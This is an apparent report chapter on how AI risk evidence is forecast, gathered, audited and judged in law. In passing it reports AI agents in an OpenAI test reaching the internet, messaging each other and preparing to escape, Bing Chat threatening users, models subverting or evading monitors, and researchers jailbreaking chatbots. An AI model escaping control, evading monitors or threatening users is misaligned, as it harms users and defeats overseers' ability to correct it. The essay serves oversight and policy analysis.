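The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) starts from the premise that a state restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. Someone must therefore be able to explain how a forecaster arrived at a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do this and argue that all three fail.

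An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. There is no comparable reference class for human extinction caused by AI. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and large industrial accidents, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

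Scientists can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid without having seen one hit Earth, because physics links the energy of an impact to its effects. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how governments respond, and there is no similar theory of either.

This leaves the forecasters' own judgment, which varies too much to be useful. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at nearly zero. Their written explanations contained the kinds of speculation anyone might offer.

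Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show who is good at forecasting unprecedented catastrophes, though a good record might otherwise justify trusting a forecaster without an explanation, as it might with a doctor. Someone who predicts elections well may know nothing about superintelligence. Scoring rules also barely penalize people for overestimating rare events. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. It would take around 100 million questions to be confident that the other would score better under one standard rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

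They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI could end the world are more likely to work in AI safety or enter a forecasting tournament about it. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to guess too high rather than too low. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

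The argument is much stronger for extinction than for smaller disasters. Epidemics, laboratory accidents and cyberattacks have all happened before, and SaferAI's models start from that history. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. By that standard, forecasting next year's AI-enabled ransomware attacks is more like forecasting car accidents for an insurer than forecasting human extinction.

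The figure of 100 million questions also assumes an unusual set of questions, in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and only one in 100 is below 1%. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and those forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. Researchers could therefore check whether a forecaster tends to exaggerate rare dangers, but they still could not show that someone who is well calibrated on dam failures and coups is also well calibrated on superintelligence.

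### Replies to the argument

Governments already act on subjective probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to help estimate the risk of nuclear power plant accidents. But engineers know how a reactor works and have decades of data on its pumps and valves, so the experts are filling gaps in a mostly well-founded model. Experts estimating the risk of an AI takeover have to supply nearly the whole model themselves.

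War is a closer comparison. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who has worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, notes that governments have to think about nuclear escalation even though countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. She also cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance of happening before 2023. By 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still saying it would not happen, they had raised this to 70%, and Russia invaded 13 days later. This shows that people can sometimes make informative forecasts about an event that others call unthinkable, though one success does not prove that the forecasters were well calibrated. They could also watch troop movements, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be for human extinction.

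Another reply is that refusing to give a number does not avoid judging the risk. A government that leaves AI unrestricted because catastrophe seems remote has decided that the risk is low enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower it. They could answer that they are comparing arguments rather than probabilities, or that people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. The second answer is consistent, but it is a view about who should lose when the evidence is poor and does not reduce the risk.

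Expressing the judgment in words instead of numbers can hide disagreements. In an exercise Hickman cites, 23 NATO officers gave widely different meanings to the same phrases about likelihood. Numbers do not entirely solve this. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk of AI doom at only 15%. But because she gave a number, others could at least see how high it was and disagree with it.

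Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes a more modest case for publishing the estimates. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he told 80,000 Hours that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the numbers could be too high or too low. He still thinks it is important to document them. A dated record lets readers see later who changed their mind and why, though that is a reason to collect the estimates and not necessarily to base laws on them.

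Short-range forecasts avoid part of the problem because people can soon check them against what happened. Suppose one person thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down a country's power grid within two years, and another thinks there is an 80% chance. After two years, one will look much more credible. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of such forecasts if the question is precise and matters in practice.

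People with very different views of the distant future often agree about the near future. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the outcomes could do little to show which side was right about extinction. Organizers would learn more by choosing questions on which the two sides disagree, such as whether an AI agent will copy itself to outside computers and evade removal for a month.

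Conditional forecasts help regulators estimate how much a rule would reduce a risk. A single probability of catastrophe does not show this, and it already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. In the 2025 epidemic study, experts estimated the same danger with and without safeguards. The median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, a reduction of about two-thirds. If the experts exaggerated the danger tenfold in both cases, safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of the risk, but they would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.085 percentage points instead of 0.85. The relative reduction is therefore more dependable than the absolute one, but a regulator needs the absolute reduction to decide whether the safeguards are worth their cost.

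## Who supplies the evidence and how it is checked

Forecasters, testers and courts need facts about AI models, and developers hold most of those facts. A developer knows what went into a model's training, how unfinished versions behaved, which tests the model failed and what users typed into it. Outsiders can usually only put questions to the finished product. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. If the maker of the dosing chatbot runs 20 tests and publishes the 15 that went well, readers can check those 15 but will not know the other five exist.

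### How the evidence gets skewed

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence on AI is biased even if every published study is honest. One reason is *selective disclosure*. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that occasionally turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Other developers could have learned from such a report, but it would have been bad publicity for Microsoft.

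Researchers also neglect harms that are hard to measure. It is easy to test whether a chatbot will insult an ethnic group, and developers have trained their models not to. The same models still associate different groups with different words and ideas, but it takes much more work to find out whether this affects, say, whom an employer hires. A regulator who relied only on existing measurements would overlook any such effect.

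Industry money influences which questions researchers ask. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found most academic computer scientists had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. Companies have little reason to pay for research into the harms of their own products, although industry funding doesn't make a result false.

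The risk of lawsuits gives companies a further reason not to look for dangers, or at least not to write them down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide's warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. California's suit against OpenAI may strengthen this incentive, because it mentions about 80 losses of control that the company itself reported, and a competitor's lawyers could conclude that keeping worse records is safer.

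Casper and colleagues propose requiring every developer to keep such records and show them to outsiders, so that a developer could no longer protect itself by writing nothing down. This is process regulation, which governs how developers work rather than what they may build. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessments, though China, the EU and South Korea partly required them.

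Most of these biases make AI look safer than it is, but others make it look more dangerous. A developer that calls its model dangerously capable also advertises its abilities, and some safety researchers depend on funding from donors who worry about catastrophes.

### Undisclosed industry ties

Casper and colleagues also accuse some advocates of evidence-based policy of hiding conflicts of interest. A 2024 article calling for such policy had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had cofounded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies.

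An expanded version in July 2025, by most of the same people, was more specific. It disclosed that Fei-Fei Li was at World Labs, Ion Stoica was executive chairman of Databricks and Anyscale, and Percy Liang had a position at Together AI. It also listed ties that Casper and colleagues had not counted, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta. It named no company for Pineau, who had left Meta by then, or for Gaël Varoquaux, a cofounder of the software company :probabl. But it did say that several authors had other affiliations, so it answered most of the complaint.

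These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The 2025 article also recommended that governments make AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, which would not obviously serve those companies. Authors' disclosures of their ties can also go out of date. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became a co-author for the 2025 version, was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer by November 2026, when CalMatters quoted him on California's plans for regulating the industry.

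### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators can correct some of these biases if they see enough. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Their conclusions about why the attack happened are therefore less certain than they would be if people had read the whole record. (Mother Jones has a conflict of interest of its own, since its parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

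In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations:

| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
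| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Covers one training run, not the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyze what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

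Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will have six weeks, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also wants them to talk freely to employees, who can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

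Some of the terms protect the assessors' independence. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce. Transluce controls its report's conclusions and can publish a list of the access it requested but did not get. Apollo Research can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said.

The larger problem is that OpenAI decides what the assessors see. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests and two give alarming results. An assessor who picks five at random has a 45% chance of seeing at least one of the two. If the developer picks the five, it can reduce that chance to zero. The blogger thezvi points out another important gap in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which is that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

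Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will get a version from which OpenAI may have removed confidential material. Companies have legitimate secrets, and publishing how a model evades its monitors could help someone misuse the model, but a regulator could read the full version without publishing it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations Newsom released in November would require evaluators to give state regulators unredacted findings.

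### Auditors and soft pressure

California has begun to regulate those who evaluate AI systems. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on two new laws. According to Random Lengths News, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

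A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the version of SB 813 then before the legislature. Under that version, a new state commission would write two sets of standards. Auditors would use the minimum standards to judge whether an AI system complies with California law, and the advanced standards to judge whether it is substantially safer than the law requires. The commission would also set procedures for suspending auditors and criteria for designating the best-qualified ones as independent verification organizations.

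A competent auditor can still hesitate to offend a client. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. Even without threats, an auditor that depends on three or four developers for access would be seriously hurt by losing one, which makes it easier to describe a borderline result as a pass. The problem Saurous described applies to his own employer, since METR is one of the organizations that OpenAI has invited in.

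CalMatters reports that Newsom's expert panel recommended licensing auditors, revoking the licenses of any that lose their independence, and considering whether state officials should assign auditors to developers. Good evidence for assignment comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings other inspectors sometimes rechecked. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

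The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that assignment would be enough without central payment and rechecks. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than repeating a months-long study of an AI model, which few organizations are qualified to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a company might answer a lawsuit with a certificate from a lenient auditor.

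On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation based on the recommendations, and he wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

### Whistleblowers and safe harbors

Employees may know about a danger that no auditor thinks to ask about. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations (California Assembly, 2025), and the California Legislature exempted their reports from the public records law. The protection covers staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company.

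This leaves out many people who might have evidence. SB 53 does not protect a contractor who built a faulty test environment, which is why Newsom's panel wants to extend the law to contractors and former employees. The law probably would not protect an employee who told an outside evaluator about a danger, either. Thezvi writes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more careful about what they tell the new assessors.

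Independent researchers face a different legal risk. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, they often have to trick it into ignoring its restrictions, which most developers' terms of service forbid. The developer could close their accounts or sue them. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a *safe harbor*, a promise that researchers who follow agreed rules and report flaws responsibly will not be punished. Security researchers in the United States already have some protection of this kind.

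A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so a safe harbor needs conditions. But if the developer decides who qualifies, it can exclude its critics. Clear rules of conduct that anyone can follow avoid this problem better than a list of approved people. Even a generous safe harbor helps only with models that outsiders can already use, so it would not have let anyone see OpenAI's agents preparing to escape in July.

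### Safety cases

Auditors, whistleblowers and independent researchers look for faults in a system, and the developer can carry on if they find none. A *safety case* instead requires the developer to show that its system is safe enough. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. The developer writes it, and an evaluator such as a regulator decides whether the probability of a catastrophe is below a set limit, for example 0.1%. The evaluator rejects an unconvincing argument even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

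Clymer and colleagues propose six steps. OpenAI's July hacking test shows what each would involve:

1. *Describe the system and its setting.* About 1,200 AI agents attempt hacking tasks in an isolated environment.
2. *List the unacceptable outcomes.* One is that an agent breaks into another organization's computers.
3. *Justify the assumptions about the setting.* The developer shows that the agents have no route to the internet.
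4. *Divide the system into parts.* One part might be a single agent and the software that monitors it.
5. *Assess each part alone.* The developer argues that no single agent could cause the outcome.
6. *Assess the parts together.* It argues that the agents could not cause the outcome by cooperating.

The real agents reached the internet and exchanged messages, so this argument would have been wrong at steps 3 and 6. An evaluator who demanded evidence for those steps might have found the weakness beforehand.

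For steps 5 and 6, developers can use four types of argument. The simplest is *inability*, that the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. OpenAI can no longer easily make this argument about Astra's hacking. It would need a *control* argument, that its safeguards would stop the model, or a *trustworthiness* argument, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. A *deference* argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that evaluators have already found trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability toward deference as models improve, although convincing arguments of the later types will require new research.

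Safety cases make assumptions visible, but they rely on many of them. An inability argument has six premises, including that the testers brought out the model's full ability and thought of roughly the same strategies as a real attacker. If each premise had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be 74%. If any premise is false, the argument no longer rules out a catastrophe, though one won't necessarily follow.

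The developer may also assume from the start that its system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. To guard against this, Clymer and colleagues recommend that evaluators also review a *risk case*, the argument that the system is dangerous. They compare the process to putting the AI system on trial.

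By November 2026 OpenAI was writing its own safety cases. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it says the embedded assessments complement them, and Transluce will see some of the documentation. But OpenAI can use or release a model without an American regulator accepting its safety case, so the company still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

### Grading the evidence

Whoever judges a safety case or a proposed law must decide how much confidence each piece of evidence deserves. Medicine has a standard method for this called GRADE, which the World Health Organization and many other bodies use to write guidelines. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons, or raise it,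 for instance when the effect is very large.

The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices is a good test of whether GRADE suits AI, because it resembles a medical trial. The question is how much AI models help novices make a dangerous virus:

| Criterion | The trial | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | The researchers assigned participants at random | Starts at high |
| Risk of bias | Graders did not know who had used AI, and the researchers chose the main outcome in advance | None |
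| Inconsistency | There is no similar trial to compare it with | None |
| Indirectness | Mostly undergraduates did harmless tasks, with models that developers have since replaced | Down one level |
| Imprecision | Only nine people succeeded, so the confidence interval is very wide | Down two levels |
| Publication bias | Developers may have run trials that they did not publish | None, but hard to check |

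The final rating is very low certainty. Another reviewer might choose slightly different deductions, but a rating above low would be hard to justify. In GRADE, very low certainty means that the true effect may be very different from the estimate. A developer could not cite this rating as evidence that its model is safe, because the rating does not show that the effect is small.

GRADE fits AI badly. A drug stays the same after its trial, but nearly every trial of an AI model will be rated down a level because the model is out of date. The rating also does not show whether the trial probably overstates or understates the effect. Newer models probably help novices more than the ones in this trial did, and a regulator would want to know that.

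GRADE is even harder to apply to evidence that involves no comparison between groups. When Astra built a working attack on a hardened browser, there was no control group, but one success was enough to prove that it could be done. GRADE is designed to estimate the size of an effect, and isn't well suited to rating a demonstration that something is possible. It also doesn't count expert opinion as a separate kind of evidence, so forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic would get no rating.

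The International AI Safety Report uses a looser method that can include all of these. The 2025 edition had 96 expert contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the United Nations. They used their own judgment to select high-quality sources, whether or not they were peer-reviewed, considering each source's originality, impact, and openness about its methods, limitations and opposing views.

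This is sensible because a model may be obsolete before a journal has reviewed a paper about it. But judging sources by impact favors famous laboratories, and readers cannot easily tell why the experts trusted one source more than another. Independence is also a difficulty here. The experts had full control over the 2025 edition's content, but the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include an employee of Apollo Research, which needs developers' cooperation for much of its work.

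The UN's climate panel, on which the report is partly modeled, offers a compromise. It rates how much good evidence there is for a finding and, separately, how far experts agree about it. The claim that AI can break into weakly defended networks would score well on both. The claim that AI helps novices make viruses would have limited evidence and little agreement, and readers could see that a second, larger trial would help more than another survey of experts.

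## What courts require before harm can justify limits on liberty

Scientists can grade the evidence that a chatbot is harmful, but whether a government may act on that evidence also depends on what it wants to restrict. Courts generally demand stronger evidence when a rule limits a more strongly protected right.

In the United States, the First Amendment to the Constitution gives speech especially strong protection. Suppose that a state writes four rules for the developer of the dosing chatbot, and that courts treat the chatbot's output as speech:

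| Rule | What the state has to show |
|---|---|
| Encrypt patients' records | A rational reason for the rule |
| Publish the chatbot's error rate | The information is factual and uncontroversial, and the duty serves a legitimate purpose without being too burdensome |
| End every conversation after two hours, whatever its subject | The harm is real, and the rule would reduce it without restricting much more speech than necessary |
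| Never discuss psychedelic drugs | A compelling need for the rule, and no less restrictive way to meet it |

The state needs almost no evidence for the encryption rule. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a law on ordinary economic activity may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 lacked evidence was therefore a policy argument. A court would have had little reason to strike the bill down on that ground unless it found the bill restricted speech or another strongly protected right.

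### Violent video games

In 2005 California banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors, relying on psychologists' studies that linked the games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

Because the law restricted games for their content, the majority applied the most demanding standard, *strict scrutiny*. California had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state admitted it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could predict such a link from conflicting studies. The majority allowed such predictions only for rules that apply regardless of content. The state bore the burden of proof in this case, and ambiguous evidence was not enough.

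Nearly all of the studies showed only a correlation, which could arise because aggressive children like violent games. Some measured what children did just after playing, but the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". One of the researchers California relied on had also testified that violence on television had effects about as large, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced them too.

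California's law might have failed even with better studies. The state had not restricted cartoons, and the majority considered this enough by itself to defeat a law meant to protect children from violent images. The industry's age ratings also already helped parents choose games, while restricting speech less than the law did.

California's SB 1119, a law on companion chatbots known as Adam's Law, may show how far this reasoning extends to AI. When its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027, operators will have to take reasonable measures to stop these chatbots from encouraging minors to kill themselves, claiming to be human, or using "excessive praise or flattery". *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the free-speech group FIRE, argues that the state is again restricting what minors may hear.

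The state has much better evidence for some of these rules than for others. A chat log can show that a chatbot encouraged a particular teenager to kill himself, which is far more direct evidence of harm than how someone fills in a missing letter in a word puzzle. The evidence on flattery is weaker. For instance, the four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI did not test flattery or study minors.

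Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the video game law was too imprecise, but he wanted the court to be more cautious about new technology. He wrote that its effects may become clear only with time, and that legislators may be better placed than judges to assess them. The majority answered that if a judge is unsure whether a new medium is different, the state has not met strict scrutiny. A court that followed Alito would probably give legislators more room to act on predictions about AI.

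Courts have since upheld some limits on what minors can see online. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied a less demanding standard than strict scrutiny when it allowed Texas to require pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, complain that the appeals court's opinion opens with horror stories and leaves out contrary research. If that description is fair, the appeals court accepted weaker evidence than the evidence the Supreme Court rejected in 2011.

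### Compulsory disclosures

Governments need less evidence to make a business disclose facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to include some information about fees in their advertisements. When commercial information is "purely factual and uncontroversial", the state has to show little more than a rational reason for requiring its disclosure. Two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show the limits of this lower standard.

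In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had acted on in each. California called this a transparency measure, but the judges said it would force companies to reveal their opinions on controversial questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. They applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement probably failed because less intrusive disclosures could also have informed users. For example, the state could have asked companies whether they moderated a category without making them define it.

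The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI regulation because it deals with risk reports. A California privacy law required companies to write one before launching an online service that children were likely to use. Companies had to assess whether the service could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. If a student researches eating disorders for school and the service then recommends more material on the subject, the company must decide which of that material is harmful before it can assess the risk. The judges concluded that the requirement made companies express opinions and act as censors for the state, and that keeping the reports confidential did not solve this.

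According to the same decision, requiring companies to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" from their services "might not create a problem". Reports under SB 53 seem to mostly fit that description. A developer that reports that its agent entered another company's network is stating a fact. If it estimates the chance that its model will help someone build a biological weapon, it is giving an opinion, but hardly anyone disputes that such help would be harmful. A duty to assess whether a chatbot spreads "extremism" would be much more vulnerable to challenge. Both decisions were preliminary, though, and the remark about acceptable risk reports was not a ruling on any particular law's validity.

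*Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the focus on whether speech is commercial. Goldman thinks the real problem is that publishers who must answer the state's questions will change what they publish. If courts came to see training a chatbot as editorial work, the state could find it hard to justify even factual questions about training.

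### Whether chatbot output is speech

These requirements apply to chatbots only if the First Amendment protects their output. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, rejected Character.AI's request to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit on free-speech grounds. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

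Character.AI had compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway wanted the company to explain how the two were similar. Games are protected because they communicate ideas, and she was not convinced that the words a language model strings together do the same. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines which posts are hateful.

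AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes the ruling for doubting that a chatbot's words are speech, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory. According to FIRE, developers make expressive choices when they select training data, adjust a model and filter its answers. FIRE also warns that without First Amendment protection, officials could impose their own ideology on what chatbots tell people. Without that protection, a state would also need little evidence of harm to ban chatbots from discussing a subject.

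Conway's ruling resolves very little. It came from one trial judge early in the case, other courts do not have to follow it, and the parties settled before an appeals court could rule on the question.

The question is easier when a person uses AI to make a political message. In 2025 Montana passed a law against deepfakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election. A political action committee then mailed voters AI-altered pictures of candidates with Pride flags. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters held that the law probably violated the First Amendment. The law treated equally deceptive images differently depending on whether they attacked or promoted a candidate, according to the Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. More evidence that deepfakes deceive voters would not have fixed that problem.

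The ruling protects only the committee and its treasurer because the Supreme Court had limited judges' power to block a law for everyone. A spokesperson for Montana's attorney general told Yellowstone Public Radio that voters deserve to know when AI-manipulated images are deceiving them (*Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026).

### Significant risk in the benzene case

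A regulatory agency may also need to prove whatever its statute requires. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace air limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. Its evidence of leukemia came mostly from much higher exposures, and it assumed that no level was safe.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Four justices concluded in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers with a significant risk that a stricter one could reduce. They gave no exact threshold, but wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly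 breathing gasoline vapor significant.

OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it did not need scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the limit, to check whether the limit was low enough. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

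The requirement comes from the workplace safety statute, so it would bind an AI regulator only if the regulator's own statute said something similar. It would also be hard to apply to catastrophes. In the forecasting studies described earlier, the median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would be 300 expected deaths a year worldwide. Over a working life of 45 years, each person's risk would be about one in 600,000, far below one in a thousand. But the chance of at least one such epidemic in that time would be about 13%, which few governments would call insignificant, though AI would account for only part of it. Legislators who use "significant risk" for AI should therefore specify whether they mean the risk to each person or to society as a whole.

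### Precaution in the European Union

EU law allows governments to act on less certain evidence. In 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. Its members feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The link was unproven, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

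Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the ban and lost. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that authorities may take precautions before scientists have fully demonstrated a risk, but not against a "purely hypothetical" risk that rests on conjecture. Authorities need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and if they reject their own experts' advice, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

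The ban also had to be *proportionate*, meaning that it had to suit its aim, be no more burdensome than necessary, and not have drawbacks out of proportion to its benefits. The judges left the Council wide discretion on these points and did not require it to wait for more research.

*Pfizer* and the video game case had different outcomes partly because they concerned different rights. A company's freedom to sell a feed additive has weaker protection than freedom of speech, in Europe as well as in America. The precautionary principle developed mainly around health and the environment, so it is less certain how much it would help a government worried about other harms, such as AI-enabled fraud.

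### Three AI rules under these standards

The table shows the evidence that would probably satisfy each standard. No court has yet ruled on most of these questions.

| Rule | US speech law | A statute requiring "significant risk" | EU precaution and proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | A few documented incidents, if the duty asks only for facts | Enough evidence of danger to justify monitoring | Documented incidents or hazards, and a limited reporting burden |
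| Required test before release | A demonstrated dangerous capability, and a valid test for it | The same, plus an estimate of how likely misuse is | An expert assessment of capability results |
| Ban based on a forecast | For a ban on certain speech, proof that the speech causes serious harm. For a ban on conduct, a rational reason | A numerical estimate that reputable scientists support | A forecast backed by tests or trials, and reasons why a milder rule would not be enough |

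The Hugging Face breach alone would do much to justify a duty to report incidents, since regulators cannot respond to break-ins they do not hear about. The duty would be most likely to survive a challenge in an American court if the required report covered what the agent did, when it happened and what it damaged.

If developers only have to run a required test and report the score, the rule mostly regulates conduct and compels a factual disclosure. If an official has to approve the result before a developer may publish an open model's weights, the developer could call the rule a *prior restraint*, a restriction on speech before it occurs. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for protecting weights is weaker because they are billions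 of numbers that nobody reads the way programmers read code.

Even under the intermediate standard for content-neutral rules, the state would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule reduces it. Astra's working attack on a hardened browser would be good evidence of the danger. But a developer could still object that the test the rule requires doesn't measure that danger, just as scores on the bias benchmark mostly reflected reasoning ability. The court would then have to consider the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.

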